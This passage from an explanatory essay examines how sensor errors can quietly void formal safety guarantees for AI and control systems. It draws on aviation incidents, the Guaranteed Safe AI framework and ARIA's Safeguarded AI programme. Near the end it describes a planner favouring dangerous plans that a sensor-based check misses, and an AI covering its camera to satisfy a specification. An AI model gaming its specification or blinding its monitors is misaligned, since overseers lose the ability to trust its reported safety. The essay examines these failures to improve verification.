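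| Revised MCAS | Switch itself off | Pilots who can fly the aircraft without it |
| VISTA F-16 | Level turn | Roll, pitch, heading and altitude |
| Airliner without reliable airspeed | Set pitch and thrust from a table | Gyroscopes, engines and trained pilots |

The car approaching a lorry is the easy case because it can brake without knowing the gap. The highway car is harder, since a false position could make it accelerate when it should brake. Braking on a false alarm is also a nuisance on an empty road and dangerous in dense traffic. If a car's monitor wrongly rejected 7% of good steps, as the water tank's monitor did, it would raise a false alarm about every 1.5 seconds at ten steps a second.

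An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback always needs some information about its state. Designers can still provide a fallback for the loss of a particular quantity if the remaining sensors do not depend on that quantity. The loss of stall protection on Air France 447 showed that switching a function off, as revised MCAS does, is not always safe.

An aircraft's fallback also has to work for much longer than the car's. The car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s. The Air France A350 with the collapsed radome had to fly for almost two hours before it could land.

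## What the sensor problem means for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want advanced AI systems to come with safety proofs like those for braking and collision-avoidance controllers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) combined several such proposals into one framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can miss rare or deliberately hidden failures, so developers of powerful systems should have to provide a proof of safety or a reliable limit on the probability of harm.

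The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that other people can check. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check it or its outputs.

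In slightly simplified form, the formal definition is:

- policy π: past observations and actions → probabilities for the next action
- world model m: state and action → a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state
- specification φ: π and m → a number between 0 and 1
- verifier V: π and m → an estimate of φ(π, m), or limits on it

The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range. For the braking car, φ could be the probability of never hitting the lorry. The world model returns a set of distributions so that designers can leave some things unspecified. If they know only that the gap sensor is accurate to within 3 m, the set can include every distribution of errors up to 3 m.

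The policy receives only observations, which come from the sensors. In the four-variable model, π corresponds to SOF, φ to REQ, and m to the combination of NAT (the physics), OUT (the actuators) and IN (the sensors). A guarantee about π and m therefore depends on the trusted-sensor assumption, just as the earlier proofs do.

### How the framework treats sensors and aircraft

Dalrymple and colleagues want dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, and they cite aircraft controllers as a case where engineers have written world models by hand. They don't discuss accidents caused by false sensor data, and none of their eight worked examples is an aircraft.

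The closest example is a self-driving car whose world model includes the car's other components, the weather and other road users. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over. The backup has to meet a smaller safety specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the environment, much like Parnas and Madey's "fail-soft" specification.

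The paper ranks world models from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers might model sensors at level 5 and accept less rigour for social phenomena. It is hard to see how level 5 would work for a sensor reading, because in some possible world the car's sensor shows 100 m when the lorry is 1 m away. A car that relied on this sensor and had to be safe in every possible world could never drive. Level 4, a model proved consistent with the laws of physics, is more plausible for a sensor, but the model would have to cover ice, dirt and wear.

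Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using redundancy to strengthen a guarantee, for example in a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar. They state that the sensors must fail independently, but thick fog can impair lidar and cameras at the same time.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme on this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for requiring such guarantees for powerful AI. In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced that nine teams would work on methods for sectors such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

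In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand for developing specialised AI systems, because general AI models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It moved the money to its verification tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), these tools would now verify software and computer hardware as well as controllers for cyber-physical systems, which had been their focus. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority, although it let the existing projects finish. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became technical adviser.

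By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects and still accepting applications. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing, £2.5 million to £3.5 million is available to each team that builds a verified product. A second team then tries to break into that product.

ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to problems with sensors. But cybersecurity does avoid much of the sensor problem. A firewall's specification, for example, can describe the data packets it receives, which the software already has in memory and doesn't need an instrument to measure.

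The programme intends to return to physical systems once its tools mature, and if it does, it will face the sensor problem again. In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the whole system. She expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will need to examine these carefully.

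AI can already produce enormous machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This makes it easier to prove that a controller is safe in a given model, but not to find out whether water can get into a vane. AI may also help with assumptions, and Ammann wants tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might have suggested repeated spikes to the designers of the A330's filter, but someone would still have needed evidence about how often real sensors produce them.

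### How a guarantee can lapse unnoticed

The sensor failures in aviation suggest an argument that applies to any guarantee of this kind:

1. The proof shows that the system is safe in the world model.
2. Whether an action is safe depends on the state of the world at that moment.
3. The system learns about that state through sensors.
4. Sensors can err by more than the world model allows.
5. Some of these errors produce readings that look normal.

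If all five premises are true, the guarantee can stop applying without anyone noticing.

Nobody disputes that the proof is about a world model, because Dalrymple and colleagues build this into their definition. Critics consider it a fatal weakness. They point out that even the world models of self-driving cars are rough approximations, and conclude that nobody should promise guarantees about the physical world. Defenders reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

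Testing also needs assumptions, but a flight test uses a real vane, so it can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to include in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a mixture of methods.

**Safety depends on the present state.** This is true of most physical actions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics could not tell us whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells, which have to be observed. But there are exceptions. The paper's examples of easier tasks include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Whether an ordered sequence is on a list of banned ones depends only on the sequence, which the machine receives as data.

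Critics argue that collecting such facts is unrealistic, since nobody can record the complete state of a human body. Defenders correctly answer that a model can leave most quantities open and state only limits for the ones that matter. The braking car's model has to include that the gap is more than 42 m, but it can leave out the lorry's colour, weight and exact position. The limit still has to be true, and the car relies on a sensor to check it.

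A system gets its state from sensors, but it can also use maps, stored records and reports from people. For example, a drone that knows it started from rest can detect some false positions that it would otherwise accept. This information goes out of date, so a system that acts in a changing environment still needs sensors to track the changes.

**Sensors can exceed the modelled error.** The best reply to this premise is that designers can include larger errors in the world model. The framework doesn't restrict them to small ones. For the car and the parked lorry, the results would be:

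| What the gap sensor can do in the world model | What the verifier can prove |
|---|---|
| Give exact readings | The car is safe if it brakes at 42 m |
| Err by up to 3 m | The car is safe if it brakes at 45 m |
| Err by up to 3 m, and freeze at any time | The car is safe if it brakes at 51 m and has a monitor that tracks the possible gaps |
| Show any value at any time | The car is safe only if it stays parked, unless it has other information about the gap |

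A guarantee that covers more sensor faults is stronger, but it requires the car to brake earlier and, past some point, to have a second source of information.

Designers can also allow for a small probability that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then

probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

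A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% chance of staying safe for an hour. Meeting aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour, would require an ε below about 3 in 100 trillion. The formula overestimates the risk, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm and one lasting fault can account for many wrong steps. Estimating ε is the larger difficulty. Airbus estimated that the kind of failure that occurred on Qantas Flight 72 would happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but it happened within the fleet's first 28 million.

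Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a backup if they appear. The guarantee is conditional on the model's accuracy, and the monitor checks that condition. Critics who object that a system with a real guarantee would not need a monitor misunderstand conditional guarantees. However, a monitor can't detect every error. It would miss a constant offset in the car's gap readings because they would still look normal.

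Another safeguard is to verify the AI's behaviour only for a short period, after which the system must pass a new verification or switch to a safe mode. Defenders add that the proof may only need to show that the backup could still take over after the next step or two. Short periods help with errors that grow over time, such as the drift of inertial sensors. They don't help with the constant offset, because every new proof starts from the same false gap.

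The argument therefore shows that a guarantee can lapse unnoticed, but not how likely this is. The probability may be small in a narrow, well-instrumented domain. One of ARIA's intended applications is balancing electricity grids, where the power flowing into a junction must equal the power flowing out. If a single meter is faulty, the readings don't balance and the fault is detectable, but an attacker who controls enough meters can make false readings balance.

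### Sensors that reveal tampering

Dalrymple and colleagues also want to make the sensors themselves more trustworthy. They adopt a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build systems from simple components, including sensors, with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications. A protocol would be guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. If somebody tampered with a sensor, it would erase its secret cryptographic keys and could no longer sign its readings, so the receiver would know not to trust them.

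This would be valuable because software can tolerate many more faulty sensors if it knows which ones they are. It could also help answer another objection, that a buyer can't tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this as an open problem in the programme thesis. A device with a protected key could at least prove its identity.

Erasing a sensor's signing keys when someone tampers with it would not have prevented the sensor failures in the aviation cases. Nobody tampered with the vanes on XL Airways Flight 888T, which froze because water had got in. A spoofed satellite receiver is also physically intact, and would sign its false position. On Qantas Flight 72, the air data unit mixed up its data before adding the parity bit, and a signature added at that point would have been valid even though the data was wrong.

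A protocol that revealed every failure would have been much more useful. For a vane, it would need a way to detect sticking, such as a small motor that tries to move the vane. A proof that this always works would depend on a model of water, heat and airflow, which someone would have to check against real vanes.

### Aviation as a precedent

Airliners are very safe even though all the guarantees for their equipment are conditional. This is a strong argument against rejecting guaranteed safe AI merely because its proofs depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The engineers' models were still imperfect, but they were good enough to save many lives.

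Aviation also depends on learning from failures. Airbus redesigned the A330's filter after a unit sent it bad data in flight, and Boeing corrected MCAS after two crashes. This works if the damage from each failure is limited and investigators can study what happened. Dalrymple and colleagues are partly concerned with AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival. Developers of such a system might be unable to correct a false assumption after the first failure, so they would have to get the assumptions right with much less operating experience than Airbus had.

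The precedent is more encouraging for less dangerous systems. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. If a stock count turns out to be wrong, the team can correct the model and carry on, so it could gradually build the kind of record that supports confidence in aircraft.

### Concepts that no instrument measures

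An angle-of-attack vane measures one defined physical quantity, so an engineer can set it to a known angle, compare the reading and state the error in degrees. Much of what an AI system needs to know is harder to check this way.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes between sensors that a system can "read" directly and perception that it has to learn. A traditional controller reads its state directly from sensors. A self-driving car uses neural networks to find roads, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images and lidar data, and so build a picture of its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that traditional methods can't establish the accuracy of this picture, because the networks are opaque and tests cover only a small fraction of possible scenes. Engineers can build a highly reliable guard to check the car's driving decisions, but if the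 guard uses the same picture and a pedestrian is missing from it, the guard will approve driving straight ahead.

The usual remedy for sensor error is a wider safety margin. If a distance is uncertain by 3 m, the designer can add 3 m to the margin. This doesn't work well when a network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, because there is no obvious margin to widen. Treating every shadow as a possible pedestrian would be safe, but shadows are so common on sunny days that the car would hardly move.

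One solution is to give the guard its own simple sensor and a narrow task. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of automatic emergency braking, in which a radar looks for obstacles ahead when the car is on a highway and traveling below 80 mph. Engineers can provide strong assurance for such a system, but it may brake unnecessarily, cause a rear-end collision, and do nothing about other dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a system between the main one and the emergency brake. If the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the intermediate system might classify it as an unknown obstacle and change lanes before the emergency brake has to act. The intermediate system would also use machine learning, so its benefit depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the main one, which is hard to establish.

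In the longer term, they propose that the car use its current picture of its surroundings to predict what its sensors should show next, then correct the picture to reduce any difference. A large difference, such as an obstacle appearing unexpectedly, would trigger slower and more careful processing. This would check the picture continuously, but a missed pedestrian who looked just like a predicted shadow would still raise no alarm.

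AI systems can also learn the world model from data. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) notes that such models predict well but usually lack explicit operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds or safety limits. A learned model may show that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but to justify a safety claim, engineers also need to know how the risk changes when a particular sensor gets worse. If the model doesn't represent that sensor separately, the verifier has no sensor assumption to examine, so someone has to add one.

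The problem is greatest for concepts such as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition that compares three values between 0 and 1. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default level and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a home robot lets someone sleep through the time for their medicine. The outcome has a value of 0.5, the default is 0.7, and waking the person would have led to 0.8, so the robot has caused harm. If the default were 0.4, it would not have. No instrument measures any of these values, and the third is the value of an outcome that never happened.

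The paper presents the definition as only a starting point. It also describes specifications in which neural networks link human concepts to physical states. Such a network would act as a sensor for harm, but engineers could not calibrate it as they would a vane, because there is no agreed true value to compare its output with.

Specifications can sometimes avoid defining correct perception. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification can require a car not to hit anything without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. This makes the specification much clearer, but the proof still needs an assumption about when the car's perception will miss someone.

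### Systems that search for weaknesses

An AI system that searches for the best plan can exploit sensor errors even if nobody intended it to. Conventional flight-control software doesn't look for situations in which its sensors are wrong. MCAS responded to a false angle-of-attack reading, but it did not compare possible flight paths and choose one on which the sensor would fail.

Suppose a planner considers many plans, of which 1% are dangerous. A safety check based on sensor data rejects 99% of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones, and its mistakes are independent. Suppose also that the dangerous plans score higher than the safe ones, perhaps because they save time by cutting corners. With these invented figures, the risk depends strongly on how the planner chooses:

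| Plans considered | Risk if it picks an accepted plan at random | Risk if it picks the accepted plan with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

The sensors and the check are equally good in every row. The risk rises because a longer search is more likely to include a dangerous plan that the check has missed, and the planner then prefers that plan. An error rate measured in ordinary operation can therefore greatly understate the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same effect for specifications, where a measure that usually tracks harm well can stop doing so once an AI system optimises for it.

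If a proof covers every possible reading within an error bound, a search can't find a dangerous plan within that bound, because none exists. The proof stops protecting the system when the real error exceeds the bound, and a powerful search is more likely to reach such cases. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create situations unlike those in its training data, and sensors may behave differently in them.

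An AI system might also change its sensors. If its specification says that the camera must never record an injury, the system can satisfy the specification by covering the camera. The formal framework can deal with this because the world model describes how each action affects both the next state and the next observation. If the specification prohibits injuries themselves and the model includes the effect of covering the camera, the verifier can reject a plan that hides an injury this way.

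This works only if the designers include every way the AI could affect its sensors, and a very capable system may find one they missed. Restricting the AI's outputs shortens the list. A system that can only propose a schedule for power stations has few ways to affect a meter, whereas a robot that can walk around the building and use tools has many more.
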